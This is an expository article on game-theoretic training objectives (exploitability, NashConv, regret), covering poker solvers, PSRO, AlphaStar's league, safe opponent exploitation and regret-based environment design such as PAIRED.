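# Training agents against their best response: what exploitability objectives reward

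## What it means to score an agent against a best response

A best-response objective scores an agent by how well it does once someone has found the most effective reply to its behavior. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do. Developers have used such objectives to train poker programs and agents for the video game StarCraft, and now use similar ones to train language models. The score can measure what the agent loses to its most damaging opponent, how much better the agent could have done, or what it ends up with after everyone else has adjusted to it. These measures lead to the same behavior only in some games.

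### Games, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each player tries to maximize its own payoff. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A player with a pure strategy always makes the same choice, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, and its payoff is an average over the possible outcomes. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives these standard definitions. In a game with many moves, such as poker, a strategy has to cover every situation the player might meet.

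Machine-learning researchers use different words for most of these game-theory terms. In the vocabulary table of *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), an agent corresponds to a player, an environment to a game, a reward to a payoff and a policy to a strategy.

In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs add up to zero, so whatever one player wins the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is an example if the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a tie gives both players 0. Games whose payoffs add up to another constant work the same way, because subtracting the constant doesn't change which strategies either player prefers.

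A general-sum game need not have this property. One classic example is Bach or Stravinsky, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* uses for teaching. Two friends each choose a concert without talking to each other. If both choose Bach, the Bach lover gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose different concerts, both get 0. The friends prefer different concerts, but both would rather go to the same one than split up.

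The number of players matters too. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who never acts and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. A three-player zero-sum game can therefore be as difficult as any general-sum game, and the strong results below hold only for two players.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is the strategy that earns its player the most against a fixed strategy of the others. For example, if a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock half of the time, ties a quarter of the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would gain the opponent nothing on average, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 a round, so paper is the best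 response. A random mixture cannot do better, because it earns a weighted average of those three results. By the same reasoning, a fixed strategy in any finite game always has at least one pure best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions.

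An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game may have several. Bach or Stravinsky has one in which both friends go to Bach and another in which both go to Stravinsky. If the Bach lover goes to Bach and the other friend goes to Stravinsky, each is following an equilibrium strategy, but both get 0.

### The minimax theorem and the order of play

Revealing one's strategy first normally seems a disadvantage. Roth (2017) works through a small election game in *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem*. One candidate, Max, campaigns on either the economy or society, and the rival, Min, campaigns on either morality or tax cuts. If Max chooses the economy, Max gets 3 against morality and −1 against tax cuts. If Max chooses society, Max gets −2 against morality and 1 against tax cuts. Min's payoff is always the negative of Max's.

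Suppose first that both players must use pure strategies. If Max announces the economy, Min answers with tax cuts and Max gets −1. Announcing society would be worse for Max. If Min has to announce first instead, its best choice is tax cuts, and Max gets 1, which is two points more than when Max announces first.

If the candidates can announce mixed strategies, going second is no longer an advantage. If Max goes first and chooses the economy with probability 3/7, both of Min's replies give Max an expected payoff of 1/7. If Min goes first and chooses morality with probability 2/7, both of Max's replies also give Max 1/7.

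John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the most a player can guarantee itself when it must reveal its mixed strategy first equals the least its opponent can hold it to when the opponent reveals first. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. The result depends on mixing, because the player who goes first reveals its probabilities but keeps the outcome of the draw secret. In rock-paper-scissors, announcing "rock" lets the opponent win with paper, but committing to play each action with probability one third does no harm, as Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*.

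Roth's proof also connects the theorem to learning. Suppose Max could secure v₁ when replying to Min but only a smaller amount v₂ when going first. Let them play T rounds. In each round, Min chooses its mixture with a learning algorithm and Max best-responds to it, so Max averages at least v₁. The algorithm guarantees that Min's average loss exceeds that of its best fixed action in hindsight by at most an amount that shrinks toward zero as T grows. Max's average play over those rounds is a mixed strategy, and some fixed action of Min's would have held it to v₂ or less. So Max averages at most v₂ plus the shrinking amount. For large enough T, this total is below v₁, which is a contradiction, so the two values must be equal.

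In two-player zero-sum games, a strategy belongs to a Nash equilibrium exactly when it maximizes the player's worst-case expected payoff. Etessami (2026) proves both directions in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*. A player can therefore find an optimal strategy without a model of the opponent, and if it plays both seats equally often, it cannot lose on average. But the strategy may fail to take advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time averages zero even against an opponent who always plays rock.

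The equivalence does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. In Bach or Stravinsky, going to Bach is an equilibrium strategy for the Bach lover, but it guarantees a payoff of only 0. The strategy with the best guarantee is to choose Bach a third of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever the friend does. That strategy is not part of any equilibrium.

### Exploitability and NashConv

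Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent gains against the strategy beyond what it would get at equilibrium. For player 1 in a two-player zero-sum game, with v for the value of the game to player 1, σ₁ and σ₂ for the two players' strategies and u₁ for player 1's average payoff:

exploitability(σ₁) = v − min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

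Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, and the player who favors rock gets −0.25 against the best response, which is always playing paper. That player's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. A player who chooses each move with probability one-third has exploitability 0.

NashConv applies to a whole set of strategies σ, one for each player. It is the sum over players of what each could gain by deviating while the others stay put:

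NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i. NashConv is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, it equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. The value of the game cancels out of that sum, so researchers can compute NashConv without first solving the game.

Papers define exploitability differently, which affects the numbers they report. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games, defines it as NashConv divided by the number of players. Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, use the word for the undivided sum, and Ganzfried uses it for the largest gain available to any one player. If the player who favors rock meets an opponent who mixes evenly, only the opponent can gain by deviating,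 and the gain is 0.25. The sum is then 0.25, the average 0.125 and the maximum 0.25. Ganzfried adds that the term traditionally applied only to two-player zero-sum games. He also says that with more players the sum is easier to minimize than the maximum, although both reach zero at the same strategies.

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a true best response by working backward through the entire tree of possible moves. This is still the usual test when the game is small enough. *NashDreamer* (2026), which studies agents that learn a model of the game they are playing, reports NashConv computed this way on the real game, without sampling. Exploitability can also be used directly as a training signal. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a language model reads a table of payoffs for a zero-sum game and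 writes a mixed strategy for each side. Its reward is 1 minus the exploitability of the pair, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best responses are calculated with a formula, and the model never plays the game against an opponent.

A low exploitability score guarantees that no opponent can gain much against the agent, but a high score can describe very different agents. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because a best-responding opponent beats each one every time, even though the first is much better at chess.

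### Learning a best response

Most of the agents discussed here learn their strategies through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to make actions with higher rewards more likely. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, those players are in effect part of the environment, so reinforcement learning yields an approximate best response to them.

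In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. This has produced very strong programs, but improving against the latest opponent does not always lead to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that best-responds to its previous version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and every version is fully exploitable. This is a practical problem in games with hidden information. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) points out that search methods in the style of AlphaZero, the self-play program for chess and Go, cannot minimize exploitability in poker, and that most of the solvers that can do so scale badly.

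### Worst-case payoff, regret and response payoff

Writers on the subject often treat three scores as one, and it helps to give them separate names.

An agent's worst-case payoff is what it earns if the other players do whatever hurts it most, regardless of their own interests. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is the value of the game minus this payoff.

Regret is the agent's shortfall from its own best alternative. Its most common form is external regret, which compares what the agent earned over many rounds with what the best single action would have earned, holding the others' actual behavior as it was. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, give the general formula. Leaving aside the average over random choices, it is:

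R(T) = max over a of Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

The sums run over rounds 1 to T, aₜ is the action the agent took in round t, and uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in that round given everything that had happened up to then. An agent has "no regret" if R(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

The response payoff is what the agent earns after the others observe its strategy and play the best response for themselves. If they have several equally good responses, the payoff also depends on which one they choose.

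In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent gains what the agent loses, so the worst-case payoff and the response payoff are equal for every strategy. Regret can still differ. The player who favors rock loses 0.25 a round to always-paper, but its regret is 1.25 a round, because always playing scissors would have won 1. Even the unexploitable one-third mixture has a regret of 1 a round against an opponent who always plays rock. When both players are at equilibrium, each player's worst-case payoff and response payoff equal the value of the game to that player, and neither player has any regret.

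In general-sum games they can differ completely, as in a game Conitzer uses where each player has two actions. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Player 1 gets one point more from U than from D, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore expects U and plays L. The only equilibrium is U and L, where each player's payoff is 1. Player 1's two actions score as follows.

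| Score for player 1 | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 1 | 0 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 1 |
| Response payoff | 1 | 2 |

An agent trained on worst-case payoff or on regret learns to play U. An agent trained on response payoff learns to play D, because player 2 then prefers R and player 1 gets 2 instead of 1. This requires player 2 to respond to a choice that player 1 cannot take back, since player 1 would rather switch to U once player 2 has chosen R. Much of the disagreement over what best-response training rewards comes from cases like this one, where the scores favor different behavior and the choice of score depends on whether others will respond, and with what aims.

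In the same game, how exploitable D is depends on the definition of exploitability. If it means the opponent's gain over equilibrium, D is not exploitable, because a best-responding player 2 gets 1 both against D and at equilibrium. If it means the harm a hostile player 2 could do, D is the worst choice. NashConv also ranks U above D, since (U, L) scores 0 and (D, R) scores 1, because player 1 could gain a point by deviating. Yet (D, R) leaves player 1 better off than the equilibrium does, and player 2 no worse off.

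Regret and response payoff differ more when a game is repeated. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) considers two players who repeat the game and both follow tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Each earns 0.6 a round, compared with 0.2 if both always defect. Tit-for-tat nevertheless has high external regret, because defecting in every round would have earned more against the other player's actual record of steady cooperation. This calculation leaves out that the other player would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

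## The case for making an agent as hard to exploit as possible

In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy with zero exploitability earns at least the value of the game, on average, against every possible opponent, including opponents nobody thought of during training and opponents who have studied the strategy and prepared for it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes equilibrium play as a robust default for this reason, and credits the same property for the superhuman poker programs of the last decade.

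Even when a strategy falls short of this, a developer who can compute its exploitability knows the most that any future opponent could gain against it.

The usual alternative is to train an agent for a high average score against a set of opponents. Suppose the agent always beats 99 of 100 opponents and always loses to the other one. Its average win rate is 99%, but an opponent who can choose how to play will choose the strategy that beats it.

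Agents can also overfit to the partners they trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a small maze. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then matched agents from different runs. These new pairs scored 34% less than agents that had trained together on the smallest map, and 72% less on the largest. Laser tag is not zero-sum, since the score counts both players' points, so the experiment measures overfitting and not exploitability. But it shows that good results against familiar opponents may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

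### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimization

The standard way to find an unexploitable poker strategy is to have two simulated players learn from their regrets. The basic rule is regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by taking that action instead of the one it chose. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probability proportional to each total. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

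Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors opens with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored 1 point more by tying, and scissors 2 points more by winning, so in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player keeps choosing moves this way, their average external regret shrinks toward zero in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

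If both players have low regret, their average strategies are hard to exploit. Let them play T rounds, and write R₁ and R₂ for their total regrets, ū₁ and ū₂ for their average payoffs, and σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ for their average strategies. A fixed strategy earns the same against player 2's average strategy as it would have earned, on average, against the strategies player 2 actually used. The definition of regret then gives:

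max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ̄₂) = ū₁ + R₁/T

max over σ₂ of u₂(σ̄₁, σ₂) = ū₂ + R₂/T

In a zero-sum game ū₁ and ū₂ cancel when we add the two lines. The left-hand sides add up to the NashConv of the two average strategies, so:

NashConv(σ̄₁, σ̄₂) = (R₁ + R₂)/T

If each player's regret averages 0.01 a round, neither average strategy has an exploitability above 0.02. This bound applies to the strategies averaged over all rounds. The players' individual strategies may still be cycling when the last round ends.

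Poker has far too many complete strategies for a player to keep a regret total for each one. Counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, keeps totals for single decisions instead. It groups together all the positions that a player cannot tell apart, such as those with the same cards in hand and the same betting so far but different cards for the opponent. Each group is an information set. The algorithm repeats four steps:

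1. Go through the whole game tree with both players' current strategies, and work out what each action is worth at every information set.
2. Add to each action's regret total the difference between its worth and that of the current strategy there.
3. Apply regret matching at every information set to get the next strategy.
4. Add the current strategy to a running average, giving each information set more weight the more often the player's own choices lead to it.

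The values in the first step are "counterfactual" because they are calculated as if the player had tried to reach the information set. They include the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead there, but leave out the player's own probability of going there. The player therefore keeps learning about situations its current strategy avoids.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets across information sets. Reducing each local regret is therefore enough to reduce regret for the whole game, which, by the equation above, lowers exploitability.

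In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of the method to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Lanctot and colleagues report that regret minimization was also a major component of Libratus, an expert program for poker without a betting limit, and that DeepStack combined it with deep learning. The basic algorithm has to visit every branch of the game on each pass, which is impossible in a game like StarCraft.

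### Fictitious play and double oracle

Another family of methods builds an equilibrium out of best responses. The oldest is fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, each player best-responds to the opponent's average play so far.

Responding to the average of past play fixes the endless cycle from rock to paper to scissors. An agent that plays itself and starts with rock moves to paper, as before. But paper is also the best response to an even mixture of rock and paper, so the agent plays paper again instead of moving straight to scissors. It keeps switching moves, but less and less often, and its average play approaches one third of each move. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

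Double oracle gives the past strategies unequal weights. Each player starts with a few strategies, and the algorithm finds the equilibrium of the small game in which only those strategies exist. Each player then finds a best response in the full game to the other's equilibrium strategy and adds it to its set. The algorithm stops when neither best response earns more than the equilibrium strategy, because the small game's equilibrium is then also an equilibrium of the full game.

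In rock-paper-scissors, players who start with only rock add paper. Paper is the equilibrium of the two-move game, so they add scissors, which beats it, and the next equilibrium is the correct one for the full game. This is the worst case, because the algorithm had to add every strategy. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibria of many larger games use a much smaller share of the available strategies.

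### Policy-space response oracles

Double oracle needs an exact best response at every step. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate one. The "strategies" in its small game are whole trained policies, usually neural networks. After starting each player with a policy that acts at random, it repeats this loop:

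1. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn at random from the other players' existing policies, with the probabilities that the current meta-strategy gives.
2. Add the new policies to the players' sets.
3. Simulate games between the policies that have not yet met, and enter the average results in a payoff table.
4. Compute a new meta-strategy from the table, which means a probability for each policy in each player's set.

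Several older methods are special cases that differ only in how they weight the policies. Putting all the weight on the newest policy means responding only to the latest opponent, which can cycle. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from the equilibrium of the payoff table give double oracle.

Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy a minimum probability instead of using the equilibrium weights unchanged, because a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents never sees the parts of the game that those opponents avoid, and may play badly there. In Leduc poker, a test game with six cards and two rounds of betting, a high minimum worked best for lowering NashConv, and a lower one for winning against fixed weak opponents.

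They also compared PSRO, and a faster parallel version of it, with neural fictitious self-play. The PSRO methods reduced exploitability faster at first but then leveled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. They attribute this to PSRO picking one complete policy at the start of a hand, while neural fictitious self-play learns an average for each decision, which matters late in a hand. The PSRO methods won more against fixed opponents. In laser tag, the parallel version reduced the loss from meeting an unfamiliar partner from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest.

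PSRO takes a lot of compute. With K policies for each of n players, the payoff table has Kⁿ entries, so 50 policies each means 2,500 entries for two players and 125,000 for three. Training the best responses usually takes even more compute, because each player needs a separate round of reinforcement learning in every iteration.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of training games by collecting one set of games and training all the players' responses on it. The simplest version did poorly in Leduc poker, because games between the current policies rarely include the unusual moves that a best response might need. The best version, which mixes in moves from the responses being trained, came close to ordinary PSRO's NashConv with half as many training games.

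They also prove a limit on how much damage the shared data can do. If players use exploratory moves with probability δ, payoffs span a range R and each response is within ε of the best, the result is within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium. But their best version used δ = 0.5, which makes the second term equal to R. No player can gain more than R by changing strategy, so at that setting the bound holds for any strategies. The good result in Leduc is therefore supported only by the experiment, which averaged three runs.

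Other researchers are changing different parts of the loop. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models generate policies that people can interpret, *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the game simulations, and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes another variant.

### Minimizing exploitability directly

Exploitability is a number that depends on the players' strategies, so in principle a program can reduce it by gradient descent, repeatedly changing the strategies slightly in the direction that lowers it fastest. This is difficult because every step requires a new best response.

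Improving the strategy and the response at the same time is a shortcut that can fail even in very simple games. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) gives the example of a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the first player receives xy from the second. The only equilibrium is for both to pick zero. If x is positive, the second player gradually moves y below zero. The first player then does better with a negative x, so it moves x below zero, and y has to go back up. The two numbers circle around zero forever because the second player has to relearn its response every time x changes sign.

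Martin and Sandholm's solution is to learn a best-response function, a neural network that takes the players' current strategies as input and returns a response for each player. Training adjusts the network to increase the players' total gain from switching to these responses, and adjusts the strategies to reduce that gain. The network can learn one response for positive x and another for negative x, so it does not lose the first when x changes sign.

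The second method keeps ten candidate responses for each player and updates the strategies against whichever candidate does best. The weaker candidates continue to learn, but with less weight. Training only the best candidate sometimes let one stay ahead of all the others, which then never improved.

The experiments covered about ten games, with 64 runs per experiment. Both methods converged faster than the earlier gradient methods in two- and three-player Kuhn poker, where each player gets one private card and the two-player version uses a three-card deck. Only the new methods converged in a three-player version of matching pennies and in a two-player game that Lloyd Shapley designed to make fictitious play fail. The comparison left out counterfactual regret minimization, which may do better at poker, because it does not carry over easily to games with a continuous range of actions. In the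 three-player games, the new methods find an equilibrium but not a strategy that is safe whatever the other players do.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, is the best-known attempt to train a robust agent in a very large game (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Players build up an economy and an army in real time and see only part of what the opponent is doing. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

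Every agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then trained twelve agents with different roles in a league, four for each of the three playable races. From time to time the league saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new opponent, and it grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.

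The league trained **main exploiters** to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that was losing badly could first practice against earlier versions of those agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation-trained starting point.

League exploiters trained against all past players to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. The league saved a copy of an exploiter when it beat every past player in more than 70% of games or reached its time limit. The exploiter then had a 25% chance of being reset.

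The league did not choose past opponents evenly. Under a rule that Vinyals and colleagues call prioritized fictitious self-play, the chance that agent A meets past player B is proportional to:

(1 − probability that A beats B)ᵖ

A larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and with p = 2 it appears 25 times as often. An opponent that the agent always beats never appears. Fictitious play with equal weights trains for a good average result, so an agent can ignore a strong but rare counterstrategy. The paper describes its rule as an approximation to training for the best worst case.

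To see which parts of the league mattered, the researchers repeated the training in a simpler setting with one map, one race and fewer training steps. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters to the league raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the standard Elo formula, the 284-point gain means winning about 84% of games against the main agents trained without exploiters. A separate measure of how hard the whole league was to exploit rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62% with the same additions.

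They also compared ways of choosing opponents when the league had only main agents. The last column gives the lowest win rate against any earlier version, averaged over training.

| Choice of opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Harder past versions more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Only the current version | 1,519 | 46% |
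| Half current version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained only against its current version was almost as strong as the best agent, but it often lost to strategies that earlier versions had used. Most of this weakness would not have been visible from the Elo rating alone.

In online matches, the final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Their opponents did not know who they were facing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches do not directly measure how AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. Training gave better evidence of robustness, since the main exploiters became less successful over time and the main agents improved against test opponents from outside the league. The exploiters' declining success could also mean that they had become too weak to find the main agents' flaws. No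 theorem guarantees that a league like this finds an unexploitable strategy, because its best responses are only as good as the training that produced them.

Game developers have since worked on making exploiters learn faster. Ubisoft describes a league for its fighting game For Honor in which the exploiters can read the opponent's neural network. Besides the usual reward for winning, an exploiter receives a penalty at each step that grows with the opponent's estimate of how well it is doing. Ubisoft compared this league with others that used different kinds of exploiters, taking the best of several runs for every league. After 24 hours of training, its main agent won more than 66% of its duels against each of the other leagues' main agents. In a simpler boxing game, an ordinary reward for landing punches worked better than the new method.

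### What equilibrium play gives up

The main objection to minimizing exploitability is that the agent wins less than it could against weak opponents, because an equilibrium strategy is the same against a beginner as against an expert.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) report exact winnings for Kuhn poker in *AlphaExploitem*. Against an opponent who bets or calls only with a king, a best response wins 0.25 chips a hand, while the equilibrium strategy they tested wins nothing on average. Against an opponent who never bets or calls, a best response wins 1 chip a hand and the equilibrium strategy wins 0.14.

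AlphaExploitem, the agent they built, tries to collect these winnings. It reads a record of all the earlier hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play. It trains against a league of its own strongest past versions, a larger pool of other past versions and a set of weak players the authors wrote by hand. The authors tested it in Leduc poker against eight weak opponents from training and twelve new ones. The table gives average winnings per hand, which the authors report sometimes in chips and sometimes in big blinds, the usual unit of betting. The last row averages their figures for the individual opponents.

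| Strategy | Opponents from training | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |

Equilibrium play won a little more than a quarter of what was available. AlphaExploitem won 72% of it against the familiar opponents and 60% against the new ones, and about half of its winnings depended on the record of earlier hands.

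The AlphaExploitem paper also reports that the agent comes close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, and concludes that learning to exploit others has not made it weaker. This is poor evidence that the agent is safe. The Kuhn player who bets only with a king also breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, and still loses 0.25 a hand to a best response. Measuring AlphaExploitem's exploitability would require computing or training a best response to it. In addition, all the weak opponents in the Leduc test played by fixed rules, so none of them could fake a weakness and then exploit the agent's reaction.

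### Restricted Nash responses

Defenders of equilibrium play can answer that an agent can choose a strategy between full safety and full exploitation. In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed the restricted Nash response. The agent starts with a model of how its opponent plays, then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. With p = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Values in between give a strategy that exploits the predicted mistakes while still giving the agent some protection if the prediction is wrong.

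An agent can win much more by becoming slightly more exploitable. Li and Huang computed restricted responses to a Leduc player who calls too often, using a perfect model of that player. At p = 0.5, the response won 46% of what a best response would have won and had only 6% of its exploitability. The trade-off was worse against other opponents, and against one who played close to equilibrium, responses with low exploitability gained almost nothing.

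In practice the agent has to learn its model of the opponent while it plays. Li and Huang's agent starts with the equilibrium strategy and counts how often its opponent takes each action in different kinds of situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when the statistical evidence is strong, and even then assumes the smallest difference that fits the evidence. It then computes a restricted response to this model. Before playing that response, the agent measures its exploitability by computing an exact best response to it, and rejects it if the exploitability exceeds a preset limit.

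This last check does not use the opponent model. If that model is wrong, the agent may win less than predicted, but its expected loss per hand, relative to the game's value, can exceed the limit only by a small numerical error. The proof also covers opponents who know the agent's strategy and adapt to it.

The experiment compared several methods against 24 Leduc opponents in matches of 800 hands, with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand. The table shows the average gain relative to equilibrium play over the last fifth of each match.

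| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Wait for proof of a weakness, then best-respond to the model | 0.034 | 11 | not computed |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the limit | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Equilibrium or best response to the model, chosen by coin flip | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
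| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

The coin flip won slightly more than the restricted response with the limit, but its exploitability was almost 14 times as high. A best response to a nearly sound opponent commits fully to an action even when the advantage is tiny, and a third strategy can exploit this heavily. Playing the best response half of the time removes only half of that danger. The restricted response is less exploitable because it has to guard against exploitation at each decision.

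A fixed p of 0.5 did nearly as well as the method with the limit, and its exploitability also happened to stay below 0.15. The limit matters when nobody knows the right p in advance. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, p = 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248.

Li and Huang also tried an opponent that pretends to be weak, then switches to a best response once the agent has changed its strategy. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent, while the same agent without a limit lost 1.25. Across three small games, they checked 36,000 hands against opponents designed to break the guarantee and found no violation.

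Safety on these terms still means giving up most of the possible winnings. The method with the limit collected only 18% of what a best response to the true strategies would have won. It was also slow to recognize opponents whose errors were small and spread over many situations. It acted against only one of twelve such opponents in matches of 800 hands, and against seven after 5,000 hands. In a larger version of Leduc, it won nothing from three opponents who would have lost about 1.3 chips a hand to a best response, because their mistakes came in a situation that rarely arose.

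The guarantee also depends on computing an exact best response to every strategy before the agent uses it. In Leduc poker, where a strategy covers 288 information sets, this takes about three milliseconds. In a game the size of StarCraft it is impossible, so developers have to rely on trained exploiters, which can find a weakness in a strategy but cannot prove that none exists.

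## The case for scoring an agent by its regret

Developers can train an agent against its surroundings as well as against opponents, by having a second program build the mazes or obstacle courses the agent trains in and rewarding that program when the agent does badly. The easiest way for the program to earn this reward is to set impossible tasks. If it walls off the goal of a maze, every agent scores zero there and learns nothing.

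Scoring by regret avoids this problem. Regret here means how far the agent falls short of the best result any agent could have achieved in the same maze. Suppose the program can choose from three mazes.

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding corridor | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program rewarded for lowering the agent's score will choose the walled-off goal, which no agent can reach. Rewarding it instead for the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own, will make it choose the winding corridor, where the agent has the most to learn.

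### Minimax regret and unsupervised environment design

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the general problem its name. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls, and a program called the designer fills them in. Each complete version of the environment is a level. With U_θ(π) for the average return of policy π in level θ, regret is:

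Regret_θ(π) = max over π′ of U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π)

A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret over all levels as small as possible. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951. Regret on a level is measured here against the best policy for that particular level, unlike the external regret that poker solvers reduce.

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret favors agents that succeed wherever success is possible. Suppose every success has a return between 0.8 and 1, every failure has a return between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds in every solvable level. That policy's regret is at most 0.2. A policy that fails in any solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so minimax regret rules it out. The proof works whenever the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group.

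### PAIRED

Developers rarely know the best possible return in a level. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The agent that the developers want to train is the protagonist. Training repeats four steps:

1. The designer builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
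4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The designer and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The designer gets no reward for a level that neither agent can solve. If the agents get a bonus for finishing quickly, the designer gets the most reward for the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to build harder levels.

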